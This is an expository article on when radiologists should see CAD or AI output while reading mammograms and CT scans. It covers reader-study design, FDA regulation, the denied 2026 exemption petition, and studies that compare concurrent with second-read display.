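# When to Show AI Assistance: Evidence from Radiology Reader Studies and Its Bearing on Human Oversight of AI

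## How a radiologist reads with computer assistance, and when its output can appear

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, is software that analyses a medical image and marks places that may show disease. One of its main uses is breast screening, for which it has been approved since 1998, according to the scoping review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. Whoever installs the software must decide whether the radiologist sees the marks while searching the image or only after searching it without them. Researchers have studied this choice with fixed sets of images, with eye trackers and in working clinics, and AI that scores whole examinations has since added more options. A person who checks an advanced AI model's work with help from another AI faces a similar choice, and radiology has the longer record of its consequences.

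### From the X-ray to the diagnosis

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast, and a screening programme offers one at regular intervals to women who have no symptoms. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe the German programme. Staff take four images, two of each breast from different angles, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds the images suspicious, both meet with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains after the conference, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound, extra X-ray views or magnetic resonance imaging. Some women then have a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for examination. Of every 1,000 women in the study, the clinics recalled 41.9, took biopsies from 10.4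 and diagnosed cancer in 6.2.

English clinics found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women in 2024/25, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). Prevalence is the share of cases in which the disease is present, so in breast screening it is about 1% or less, allowing for undetected cancers.

People are more likely to miss a target when it rarely appears. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when a target appeared in 50% of displays, 16% when it appeared in 10%, and 30% when it appeared in 1%. One proposed explanation is that people searching for rare targets give up sooner and require more evidence before reporting one.

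A reading often takes half a minute, and an experienced radiologist does not go over the image line by line. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* cites work in which radiologists' eyes reached two-thirds of cancers within the first second of viewing a mammogram. Deciding what the eye has landed on takes longer. Researchers use eye tracking to work out where a reading failed, and *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) explains the usual classification. In a search error the eyes never land on the cancer, in a recognition error they land on it briefly and move on, and in a decision error they dwell on it or return to it but the reader still reports nothing. A study of lung nodules on chest X-rays found about 30% search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors, while *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes the traditional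 view as roughly equal shares in lung, breast and bone images.

A mark can correct a search error simply by drawing the reader's eye to the spot. It is less clear how a mark helps with a decision error, since the reader has already looked at the spot and thought it harmless. Samulski and colleagues (2010), in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, argue that much of the disappointment with early CAD arose because it was designed to prevent oversights, while many missed cancers are misjudgements and readers often dismiss correct marks.

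### What the software puts on the screen

Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, used a typical product of the older kind. It puts an asterisk on a possible mass, a triangle on possible microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium, sometimes an early sign of cancer) and a four-pointed star where it detects both. A larger symbol means a higher computed likelihood of cancer. At the threshold the researchers chose, the software had a sensitivity of about 85% for masses and 98% for calcifications. It also made false marks, on places without disease, averaging 1.5 per examination for masses and 1.0 for calcifications. A lower threshold catches more cancers but produces more false marks. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes this trade-off for CAD in general.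 Of the 119 women whose cancer was correctly marked in Gilbert and colleagues' study, the readers did not recall 22.

Newer systems use neural networks and add scores. According to *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, Transpara, a widely studied Dutch product, scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100 and uses the highest of these to derive a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* adds that 1 to 7 counts as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate and 10 as elevated, and that the manufacturer calibrates the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations fall on each score. Even a woman who scores 10 is therefore unlikely to have cancer. About 100 women in 1,000 get that score, and more than 90 of them would be healthy even if the group included every woman with a detectable cancer.

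### Measuring the reader, and counting false marks

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls positive, specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls negative, and the recall rate is the share of all screened people whom the clinic calls back. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Lee, Abraham and colleagues, 2023) reports American values for 2011 to 2018. Tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of thin slices through the breast, has become the most common screening method in the United States. Radiologists using it recalled 8.3% of women, with a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 92.2%. With ordinary digital mammograms, they recalled 10.3%, with a sensitivity of 87.6% and a specificity of 90.2%. Both recall rates are at least about double the German rate.

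These figures depend on which women count as having cancer. Lee and colleagues counted cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the mammogram. Gilbert and colleagues also counted cancers found at the next screening three years later, and some found after that. By that standard, their readers, who had CAD, recalled only 126 of 312 women with cancer, or 40%. Presumably many of the later cancers were not yet visible.

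A reader who recalls women on slighter suspicion catches more cancers but also recalls more healthy women, so a single pair of sensitivity and specificity values partly reflects the reader's threshold for recall. Researchers therefore ask readers to score their suspicion for each case, vary the cut-off, and plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity). The area under this curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Much of the curve lies at cut-offs that produce too many false positives for screening, so Samulski and colleagues used only the part with false-positive rates up to 10%.

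An AUC does not depend on prevalence. The worth of a mark does, heavily. Assume 1,000 women, 5 of whom have cancer, and software that marks 90% of cancers and makes an average of 2 false marks per examination:

- cancers marked: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
- harmless places marked: 1,000 × 2 = 2,000
- false marks for each cancer marked: 2,000 ÷ 4.5, or about 440

Two false marks per examination is realistic for older products. *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* cites an average of 1.80 per patient on normal mammograms. Newer software makes fewer. In *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms*, older CAD put false marks on 83% of 242 cancer-free examinations, while an AI-based product put them on 52% and made 69% fewer false marks per image. A 69% reduction would bring the 440 down to about 140, and a reader who treated every mark as harmless would still nearly always be right.

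On a test set in which 500 of the 1,000 cases have cancer, the older software would mark 450 cancers and still make 2,000 false marks, so the ratio of false marks to correct ones would drop to a little over 4. This is part of Kunar's complaint that developers typically test CAD on sets rich in cancers. A reader who sees one correct mark in five will treat marks differently from a reader who sees one in several hundred.

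A correct mark helps only if the reader would otherwise have missed the cancer. If a reader alone finds 4 of the 5 cancers, and the software's misses are unrelated to the reader's, the software correctly marks 0.9 of a cancer per 1,000 women that the reader would have missed, with about 2,200 false marks for each such cancer. The true ratio is probably higher, because the software seems to do worse on the cancers that readers miss. Gilbert and colleagues' software correctly marked 94% of the cancers that radiologists had found at the original screening, but only 17% of the cancers found later.

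### Six points at which the output can appear

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has a faint mass in her left breast, less than a centimetre across. In her right breast, overlapping normal tissue looks a little like a mass. The software marks both places and scores the examination as highly suspicious. How the radiologist proceeds depends on when that output appears.

In triage, the output appears before the reading, as a label in the worklist. Vara MG, the German system that Eisemann and colleagues studied, tags the least suspicious examinations as normal. It tagged 56.7% of examinations. This woman's examination has no tag, so the radiologist can infer that the software did not rate it among the least suspicious. If the software had missed the mass, the radiologist would have opened the case under the label "normal" and might have spent less time on it. The median reading took 16 seconds for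 tagged examinations and 30 for the rest, though tagged cases may be easier. Radiologists can overrule the tag, and in the group where at least one radiologist used the system, clinics still found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations.

In a concurrent read, the marks are available from the start. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance* (Nair, Screaton and colleagues, 2017) describes a radiologist accepting or rejecting each mark, then searching for anything unmarked. In this example, the radiologist looks at the two marks first, judges the left one suspicious and the right one harmless, and should then search the rest of both breasts. A radiologist who skipped that search would be using the software as what *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* calls a first reader, and no product was licensed for that use when the guide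 was published.

Output can also appear on request for a chosen spot. Samulski and colleagues built a workstation on which the reader clicks on a suspicious place and sees the software's outline and score for that place alone, with no way of showing all the marks together. This display does not help with search errors, as its designers say, because a radiologist who never looked at a mass will not click on it. Nine readers using the display raised their average rate of correctly located cancers, at low false-positive rates, from 25.1% to 34.8%. Most of the gain came from the five readers who were not radiologists. The four radiologists went from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one of them got worse.

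*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) then compared output shown when the reader clicks with ordinary marks, using 12 readers and 200 examinations. Accuracy, measured as a partial area under a curve of this kind, rose from 0.57 unaided to 0.62 with output on request and did not change with ordinary marks. However, output on request can help only if readers ask for it, and Kunar's volunteers, students with no training in mammography, did so on only 34% of trials.

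In a second read, the radiologist first completes an unaided reading. Gilbert and colleagues' readers recorded any abnormality they saw, then displayed the software's marks, re-examined the marked areas, and recorded any additional findings and a recommendation. The marks give radiologists another chance to catch an abnormality they missed, but also make them look again at harmless tissue. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required this order for digital mammograms. It adds that radiologists must not drop a finding of their own because the software did not mark it. If radiologists follow this rule, the marks can add recalls but not remove any, so sensitivity stays the same or rises, and specificity stays the same or falls.

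A safety-net alert appears only when the reader has called a case normal and the software rates it highly suspicious. A radiologist who flags this woman's left breast never sees one, but a radiologist who passes the case gets an alert outlining the suspicious region and must accept or reject it. Among 260,739 women in Eisemann and colleagues' AI group, the software rated 3,959 examinations suspicious enough for an alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 11 alerts per cancer, compared with 440 false marks per cancer. Some of the researchers work for Vara, and the other radiologist may have caught some of the 204 cancers without the alert. The alert also depends on a high threshold, so it will miss fainter cancers.

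Finally, the software can act as an independent reader, whose output the radiologist does not see while judging the case. This arrangement is modelled on ordinary double reading. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes a programme in which two radiologists read without seeing each other's judgement, and a third, who knows both judgements, settles disagreements in a step called arbitration. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* adds software to such a pair. Any case that gets the software's top score goes to the consensus meeting, where the radiologists can see the output. If both radiologists had judged this woman's mass normal, the score would still have sent her case to that meeting.

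A formula can also combine the reader's judgment with the software's. Samulski and colleagues took a weighted average of each reader's score and the software's score for the places the reader had reported. The four radiologists reached 32.7% this way, against 29.3% when they clicked for the software's output and weighed it themselves. Four readers are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that a person who sees advice may not use it as well as a simple formula would.

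### What early and late display trade against each other

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, despite contrary evidence one could have used. It can lead to errors of omission, such as failing to recall a woman with a visible cancer because the software did not mark it, and errors of commission, such as recalling a healthy woman because of a false mark. In the example of 1,000 women, the software makes 2,000 false marks and leaves half a cancer unmarked on average, so there are far more chances for errors of commission than of omission, though each chance for an error of omission involves a cancer.

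Neither error can be identified from a single reading, because the radiologist might have made the same mistake without the software. In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, readers recalled 7% of healthy women whose mammograms had marks and 2% of those whose mammograms had none. The higher rate could reflect errors of commission, or it could arise because software tends to mark tissue that also looks suspicious to people. To tell which, researchers need readings of the same cases with and without the marks.

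Showing the output early may save time and direct the search. Nair and colleagues found that radiologists' average time for a chest scan fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes with concurrent reading, although the marks came from radiographers, the staff who operate the scanners, rather than software. A second read takes two rounds, which Nair and colleagues suggest is one reason CAD for lung nodules was never widely adopted. However, the extra round may provide a first judgement that is independent of the software. This is useful to the extent that people and software make different mistakes, because a reader who has already seen the marks is no longer a separate check on them.

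Showing the computer's marks only after a reader's first look may not make that look fully independent. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers covered less of the image on their first look when they knew marks would follow than when no marks were coming. Expecting the marks seems to have been enough to shorten the search.

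## How reader studies are run and what the FDA asks of them

Most of the evidence on assisted reading comes from reader studies, in which clinicians read a fixed set of cases whose correct diagnoses are known, under two or more conditions. Readers who search less carefully because they expect the software to mark the images may also do worse when they read without it, which makes the software look more useful than it is. This flaw could mislead anyone who wants to learn from radiology when to show machine output. It could also affect which products reach clinics, because a company that wants to sell marking software for mammograms in the United States must show the FDA that the software improves readers' performance, and it typically does so with a reader study.

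### Many readers and many cases

Researchers who want to know about radiologists and mammograms in general need a sample of each, so they usually use a multiple-reader multiple-case (MRMC) design. A study with only one radiologist or one mammogram would describe only that radiologist or mammogram. In a fully crossed MRMC study, every reader reads every case both with and without the software. *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) explains that the analysis must allow for variation among both readers and cases if the average result is to hold for others.

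The design can detect small effects because much of the variation cancels. Some radiologists are better than others, and some cancers are easier to see, but this is so with and without the software. When researchers subtract the unaided result from the aided one for the same readers and cases, these differences drop out. Some uncertainty remains, because the software may help some readers or cases more than others, and because a reader may judge the same image differently on another day. With R readers and C cases, the variance of the average effect is roughly

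V(readers) / R + V(cases) / C + V(noise) / (R × C)

where V(readers) is the variance of the effect from reader to reader, V(cases) its variance from case to case, and V(noise) the variance left over in individual readings.

Adding cases does not reduce the error that comes from differences between readers. If the software's effect on AUC varies between readers with a standard deviation of 0.03, the average effect across 3 readers has a standard error of 0.03/√3, or about 0.017, from this variation alone, however many cases they read. With 19 readers it falls to about 0.007. A true gain of 0.02 would be hard to tell from chance with 3 readers. Small panels are still common. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* reviews 51 studies. The median number of readers was 6, and 35 of the studies had fewer than 10.

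### The FDA's advice on a fair test

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) advises companies on how to run such studies, though a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. The first version dates from 2012, and in July 2026 the FDA still listed the September 2022 version as final. The FDA names several aspects of the software's use that can change how well clinicians perform, starting with the timing of the output, such as concurrent or second reading. The others are the physical form of the marks, their number, and what the user knows about the abnormalities the software looks for.

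The FDA generally prefers a control in which clinicians read in the conventional way, without the software. For second-read software, a company may instead use double reading by two clinicians. A company may also compare its software directly with an earlier product.

The FDA recommends including AUC or a similar summary of the ROC curve in the main analysis, alongside sensitivity and specificity. It wants these two to come from an explicit decision, such as whether to recall the patient, rather than a cut-off that an analyst later applies to the scores. Readers can provide the data for all three measures by deciding on recall and then scoring their suspicion. If marks only lower readers' threshold for recall, sensitivity and specificity change but AUC does not. Conversely, AUC can rise because readers reorder their scores among women they would never have recalled, which changes nothing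 for patients.

A field test in working clinics would be the most realistic, but it must be very large when the disease is rare. At 5 cancers per 1,000 women, a study with 100 cancers needs 20,000 women, and 10 readers who read every case twice would make 400,000 readings. With 100 cancers and 100 healthy cases, they would make 4,000. The FDA therefore lets companies enrich the set with diseased cases. It also allows a "stress test", in which the set contains a larger share of difficult cases than a clinic would normally see. It advises against choosing cases by how the software performs on them, because a company could then fill the set with cancers that its product marks.

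In an appendix on bias, the FDA explains that enrichment makes the share of recalled women who have cancer meaningless unless researchers correct it for the true prevalence. A reader with 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity is right in about 90% of recalls when half the cases have cancer, but in about 4% when 5 women in 1,000 do. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not depend directly on prevalence, but readers may notice that cancer is common in the set and read differently, which the FDA calls context bias. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes keeping readers unaware of the prevalence as good design, though this is hard to do when half the cases have cancer.

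Including many difficult cases can exaggerate the software's benefit if it helps most with those. A handful of readers from one clinic may not resemble the radiologists who will buy the product. The diagnoses used to score readers' answers can also be wrong, since a woman whom researchers count as healthy may have a cancer that follow-up would have found. Readers also know that no patient depends on their answers, which is one reason results from working clinics can differ.

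### One design for each timing

The FDA matches a reader study's design to the timing of AI assistance that the company intends to put on the label. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* describes the same matching in the 2012 version of the guidance.

The FDA suggests a sequential design for second-read software. The reader judges a case alone and records the result, then immediately sees the software's output and records a second result. Both steps can take place in one session.

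For concurrent software, the FDA suggests a crossover design with sessions at least four weeks apart. Readers interpret half the cases (group A) without the software in the first session and with it in the second. They interpret the other half (group B) in the opposite order. If readers perform better in the second session, that improves the results with the software on group A and without it on group B, so the advantage cancels when researchers average over the two groups.

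The FDA discusses two weaknesses of the sequential design. Readers may undercall in the unaided step because they know help is coming. They also spend more time on the case before giving the aided answer, so some of the gain may come from looking twice. Whether the extra time is a flaw depends on how clinics will use the software. In clinics that use it for second reading, readers also look twice, although they could do that without the software. Concurrent use involves no second look, so a sequential study would overstate the software's benefit in clinics that use it that way.

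To reduce undercalling, the FDA suggests withholding the output on a random share of cases and telling readers whether a case has output only after they have given their unaided answer. Readers who cannot count on help have more reason to search carefully, though they are presumably still tempted not to if most cases come with output.

The main worry in a crossover study is that readers will remember images from the first reading. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) cites experiments in which observers recognised images slightly better than chance after gaps of minutes to a few days. A gap of 50 days eliminated conscious memory. Recognition of non-medical pictures fell sharply over the first month, but people might still remember a year later any picture they remembered at the end of that month. The FDA's four-week gap is therefore a reasonable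 minimum, but it does not guarantee that readers have forgotten the images, and the agency says that longer gaps may be advisable.

Researchers often leave less than 28 days between readings of the same cases. Haygood and colleagues reviewed 110 reader experiments in two radiology journals and found 68 in which readers' memory of the cases could affect the results. The median gap between readings was 14 days. Of the 52 experiments that reported whether they had a gap, only 19 had one of 28 days or more. In 15 of the 68, at least one condition came at the same point in the order for every reader, so any help from memory did not cancel out across conditions.

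*Dedicated computer-aided detection software for automated 3D breast ultrasound* used a careful design. Its eight readers had CAD for half the cases in each session, with a new random order for each reader and at least eight weeks between sessions. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, however, three radiologists read all 180 cases with CAD marks first, then without them at least two weeks later. Anything they remembered would have helped the unaided reading and made the marks look less useful.

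Some studies also test a different timing from the one they name. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* describes its CAD as a concurrent reader, but its six radiologists read the chest X-rays without CAD and then re-read them with it in the same sitting, so its results are evidence about second reading.

### Whether the choice of design changes the answer

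*What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues, 2010) examined two studies that included both kinds of unaided reading. In one, 3 radiologists looked for lung nodules on chest X-rays from 200 patients. In the other, 19 readers looked for polyps on CT scans of the bowel (CT colonography) from 100 patients.

| Average result per patient | Unaided, separate session | Unaided, just before the output | With CAD |
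|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, AUC | 0.727 | 0.737 | 0.740 |
| Bowel scan, AUC | 0.711 | 0.716 | 0.727 |
| Bowel scan, sensitivity | 46.6% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Bowel scan, specificity | 92.9% | 91.7% | 90.4% |

Readers had slightly higher AUCs when the output was about to appear, whereas undercalling would have lowered them. On the bowel scans, they identified a few more of the patients with polyps but also raised a few more false alarms, so they may just have been more willing to report something. If expecting marks shortened their search, it did not lower their AUC.

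On the bowel scans, CAD raised sensitivity by 5.5 percentage points compared with unaided reading in a separate session, and by 3.4 points compared with the unaided reading just before the CAD output was shown. Obuchowski and colleagues conclude that the estimated effect of CAD is similar with either design. The two estimates are close in absolute terms, but the second is more than a third smaller than the first.

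The sequential comparison was also more precise. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in AUC on bowel scans ran from 0.0003 to 0.022 in the sequential comparison and from −0.002 to 0.034 in the crossover one. Only the sequential interval excludes zero, even though its estimate of the gain is smaller. The sequential comparison was more precise because readers' AUCs with and without CAD were more closely correlated, at 0.95 compared with 0.83 in the crossover comparison. If two results each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). The variance of the gain should therefore be about 3.4 times as large in the crossover comparison, since (1 − 0.83)/(1 − 0.95) = 3.4. The variance ratio calculated from the standard errors for the AUC per patient is 2.7.

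A sequential study can therefore give a company a conclusive result for less money. Some of the high correlation probably arises because readers stay close to the answer they have just recorded, which would be an effect of the timing.

These data do not settle how much readers gained from looking twice, because both comparisons use the same aided results and so include any such gain. The chest X-ray study adds little either way, because it had only 3 readers and its crossover interval for the gain in AUC ran from −0.091 to 0.116.

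### The rule on reader performance

Until 2020, marking software for mammograms was in class III, the FDA's strictest class, where each product needs premarket approval. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved it to class II, along with software for breast ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay. A company now files a premarket notification (510(k)) to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the FDA agrees, it clears the product.

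The order created a new section of the federal regulations, 21 CFR 892.2070. Under it, a company must show that its software improves reader performance in the intended population when readers follow the instructions for use. The label must describe the intended reading protocol and the training that users need. The section applies to software that marks places, which the FDA abbreviates as CADe, and the agency has separate sections for related products:

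- CADx (892.2060) gives a diagnostic score for a suspicious finding that the user has picked out.
- CADe/x (892.2090) combines detection and diagnosis.
- CADt (892.2080) does triage, for example by suggesting which cases to read first.

The 2022 guidance on reader studies covers CADe and the detection part of combined systems. The FDA asks companies with products in the other classes to contact it about their evidence.

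The FDA has also come to accept concurrent display. It once required the second-read order for digital mammograms, but by 2012 its guidance included a study design for concurrent products. During the 2020 reclassification, a commenter asked about software that shows marks during the radiologist's standard review. The FDA answered that such a product would likely fall under the new section if it was made for one of the listed uses.

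The Gray Sheet's *FDA Panel Backs Testing Of Concurrent And Sequential Mammography CAD* (2008) reports that the FDA's advisers recommended that companies test mammography CAD both concurrently and sequentially. That would have produced evidence on timing for every such product. In its current guidance, the FDA asks only for reading conditions that fit the intended use. A company with a concurrent product therefore need only compare it with unaided reading, which doesn't show whether the same software would have helped more as a second read. One study could test both uses, since the FDA notes that a crossover study can include more than two conditions.

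Clearance also does not show that radiologists follow the protocol on the label. A commenter on the 2020 order asked the FDA to require periodic retraining of users and, where necessary, data from clinical use. The FDA declined both requests. It considered the labelling and training conditions sufficient, pointed to nearly 20 years of regulating these products without required follow-up studies, and said it had received no device reports about them in the previous 10 years.

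The lack of reports is weak evidence. The Radiological Society of North America pointed out in its comments to the FDA (RSNA, 2026) that radiology AI can fail silently, through a missed finding or delayed diagnosis rather than an obvious malfunction. A radiologist who opens the marks too early and then misses a cancer is unlikely to file a report about the software.

A reader study measures accuracy on a fixed set of images, so a company can meet the FDA's rule without showing that patients benefit, such as by having cancers treated earlier or living longer. RSNA notes that prospective clinical trials of AI devices remain relatively scarce.

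### The 2026 petition

Companies have tried to loosen this review. The latest attempt was a petition dated 22 October 2025, which the FDA denied on 1 April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Harrison.ai, which sells software for chest X-rays and brain scans, asked the FDA to exempt CADe, CADx, CADe/x and CADt products from premarket notification if the manufacturer already had a clearance for a product of the same general kind. For a triage (CADt) product, the earlier clearance would have had to be for triage as well.

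According to the American College of Radiology (2026), manufacturers would still have had to meet the existing conditions for each class. They would also have had to monitor performance after release and sell only to sites that trained their users. Software users would have had to be qualified to interpret images without the software's help.

Harrison.ai (2026) argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that American patients are waiting for tools already in use elsewhere. It cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and an estimate that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports the petition's complaint that manufacturers often cut their products down to a few narrow functions for the American market.

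Most public comments opposed the exemption, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. RSNA argued that success with one product does not carry over to another, because performance depends on the training data, the patients, the type of image and the clinic's workflow. An earlier federal plan to lift review for broad classes of radiology software had met similar opposition, and the Biden administration dropped it, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

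The FDA gave much the same reason in its decision letter. In Carey's account, the agency wrote that clearance of one product does not show that a manufacturer is proficient in the processes another would need. It also objected that manufacturers would judge the risks of their own products and write their own monitoring plans, and the FDA would have no mechanism to evaluate those plans. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, adds that the agency considered the exemption contrary to the public interest and beyond its legal powers.

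The petition had also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe or effective. The FDA rejected this claim because physicians often cannot tell whether a mark on a screening mammogram is correct without a biopsy, and may discover an error only after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis.

According to the letter, over several years the FDA put every 510(k) under one CAD product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. Many of these companies already had a clearance for another CAD product. The FDA concludes that experienced companies still submit inadequate evidence, while Harrison.ai takes the holds as a sign that the FDA's expectations need another look. The holds alone are not enough to show who is right, since both poor studies and unreasonable demands would lead to them.

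The FDA pointed to predetermined change control plans as an alternative to the exemption. Under such a plan, a company specifies updates in advance and can then make them without a new submission. A June 2026 FDA order, *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software*, creates a class for quantitative imaging software with these plans. The order does not change the advice on reader studies for CADe.

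Harrison.ai supports a larger change, proposed in the public comments, which is to accept standalone tests in place of MRMC studies. Standalone tests compare the software's output with the truth and involve no readers. Harrison.ai says that MRMC studies are costly and often unlike real practice, and that clinicians routinely verify the software's output. The American College of Radiology made a similar suggestion in case the FDA granted the petition. It said that if only people qualified to read without the software may use it, proof that it improves their reading may matter less. The cost is a fair point, especially for a product that looks for more than 100 findings, since a study would need enough cases of each.

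But standalone tests would miss too much, because they don't measure how readers use the software's output. Readers in Gilbert and colleagues' study passed over some of the cancers that the software had correctly marked, and a standalone test would have counted those marks as successes. Such a test also could not have shown that output on request helped readers in Hupse and colleagues' study while ordinary marks did not.

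## Reader studies that compared concurrent and second-read display

A company can satisfy the FDA by showing that readers do better with its software than without it, so evidence on whether concurrent or second-read display works better comes mainly from researchers who tested both on the same images. Most used CT scans of the bowel or lungs. Readers usually found slightly more abnormalities with second-read display than with concurrent display, but they took much longer. Several of the studies have flaws that could have produced the small difference in detection.

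### Polyps on bowel scans

Radiologists search CT scans of the bowel for polyps, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. In *CT colonography* (Taylor, Charman and colleagues, 2008), 10 radiologists read 25 scans containing 69 polyps, once with second reading and once with concurrent reading, six weeks apart. For polyps of at least 6 mm, the odds of detection were 1.5 times the unaided odds with second reading (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 2.2) and 1.3 times with concurrent reading (0.9 to 1.9). A reader who finds half of these polyps unaided would find 60% with second reading and 57% with concurrent reading.

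When Taylor and colleagues included the smaller polyps, the odds of detection with concurrent reading were 0.76 times those with second reading (0.57 to 1.01). Concurrent reading saved 2.9 minutes per scan. Its AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.86 for second reading and 0.83 for unaided reading. AUC takes false alarms into account, so readers can find fewer polyps and still have a higher AUC. With only 25 scans, the differences in detection and AUC could both be chance.

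A larger study favoured second reading more clearly. Sixteen experienced radiologists read scans from 112 patients, half of whom had polyps. They read each scan unaided, with second-read CAD and with concurrent CAD, in random order and at least a month apart. The share of patients with polyps whom they identified rose by 7.0 percentage points (4.0 to 9.8) with second reading and by 4.5 points (0.8 to 8.2) with concurrent reading. Specificity fell by similar amounts, 2.5 points with second reading and 2.2 points with concurrent reading.

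Among patients with polyps of at least 6 mm, the gain over unaided reading was 7.1 points (3.0 to 11.1) with second-read CAD and 4.2 points (−0.5 to 8.9) with concurrent CAD. The researchers concluded that concurrent CAD is less effective. However, these figures don't compare the two timings directly. One gain can be statistically significant and the other not, even if the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Here the difference is about 3 points, and the intervals overlap heavily.

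### Nodules on lung scans

Lung nodules are small round spots that are usually harmless but can be an early sign of cancer. The biggest difference between concurrent and second-read display comes from an experiment in which four radiologists read 50 chest scans with concurrent CAD and then, typically 14 weeks later, with CAD as a second reader. They found 68% of nodules larger than 4 mm unaided, 68% with concurrent marks and 75% with second-read marks. A scan took them 294 seconds unaided, 274 with concurrent marks and 337 with second-read marks.

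All four radiologists did the second-read session last, so anything they remembered from earlier would have helped second reading. It would also have helped the unaided reading at the start of that session, which could have hidden a small gain from concurrent marks. Still, if the figures are right, the only benefit of concurrent marks was that they saved the radiologists 20 seconds. Since the same marks helped them find more nodules when shown after the unaided reading, they must have either dismissed more of the correct marks when reading concurrently or missed nodules they would have found alone.

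Faccioli, D'Onofrio and Pozzi Mucelli (2010), at the University of Verona, also favoured second reading. In *Evaluation of a method of computer-aided detection (CAD) of pulmonary nodules*, they report that it raised sensitivity significantly compared with both unaided and concurrent reading. But according to AuntMinnie, two board-certified radiologists did the unaided and second readings, while two residents, who were still in training, did the concurrent readings. The residents might have found fewer nodules regardless of when the CAD marks appeared.

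The same problem affects the Verona reading times. The residents took 195 seconds per scan with concurrent marks, and the radiologists took 135 seconds unaided and 330 with second reading. Residents may be slower readers anyway, so concurrent marks may not have slowed anyone down. The comparison between 135 and 330 seconds is sounder because the same two radiologists read both ways. The software made about four false marks per scan, and checking them presumably took much of the extra time.

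*Computer-aided detection of lung nodules on multidetector CT* (Matsumoto, Ohno and colleagues, 2013) compared the two timings by having the same six radiologists read 50 scans both ways. Their figure of merit, which like AUC rewards readers for scoring true findings above false ones, was 0.70 with concurrent reading and 0.72 with second reading, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35). Reading time averaged 132 seconds with concurrent reading and 210 seconds with second reading.

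Matsumoto's group had found much the same in an earlier study with four radiologists and 48 patients, described in AuntMinnie's *Concurrent lung CAD equivalent to second read* (2010). On low-dose scans, the average figure of merit was 0.69 unaided, 0.71 with second reading and 0.72 with concurrent reading. Individual readers differed more widely. Two radiologists did better with concurrent marks, by 0.05 and 0.06, and the other two did better with second-read marks by the same amounts. The software had a sensitivity of only about 60%, and its marks improved the average by just 0.02 or 0.03 over unaided reading. That left little room for timing to affect the average, so the similar results are poor evidence of how timing would matter with better software.

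In two studies that used newer software, the marks helped much more. In *Performance and reading time of lung nodule identification on multidetector CT* (2021), three junior and three senior readers looked for 340 nodules of up to 10 mm on 150 scans. Their sensitivity was 64% unaided, 80% with concurrent reading and 82% with second reading. Concurrent and second reading did not differ significantly in sensitivity, specificity or AUC. Reading a scan took 156 seconds unaided, 124 with concurrent reading and 197 with second reading.

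Even if the 2-point lead for second reading is real, it is expensive:

- extra nodules found: 340 × 0.02 = 6.8
- extra reading time: 150 × (197 − 124) seconds, or about 183 minutes
- time for each extra nodule: about 27 minutes

Whether that is worth paying depends on how many of those nodules matter. Many are too small to change a patient's treatment.

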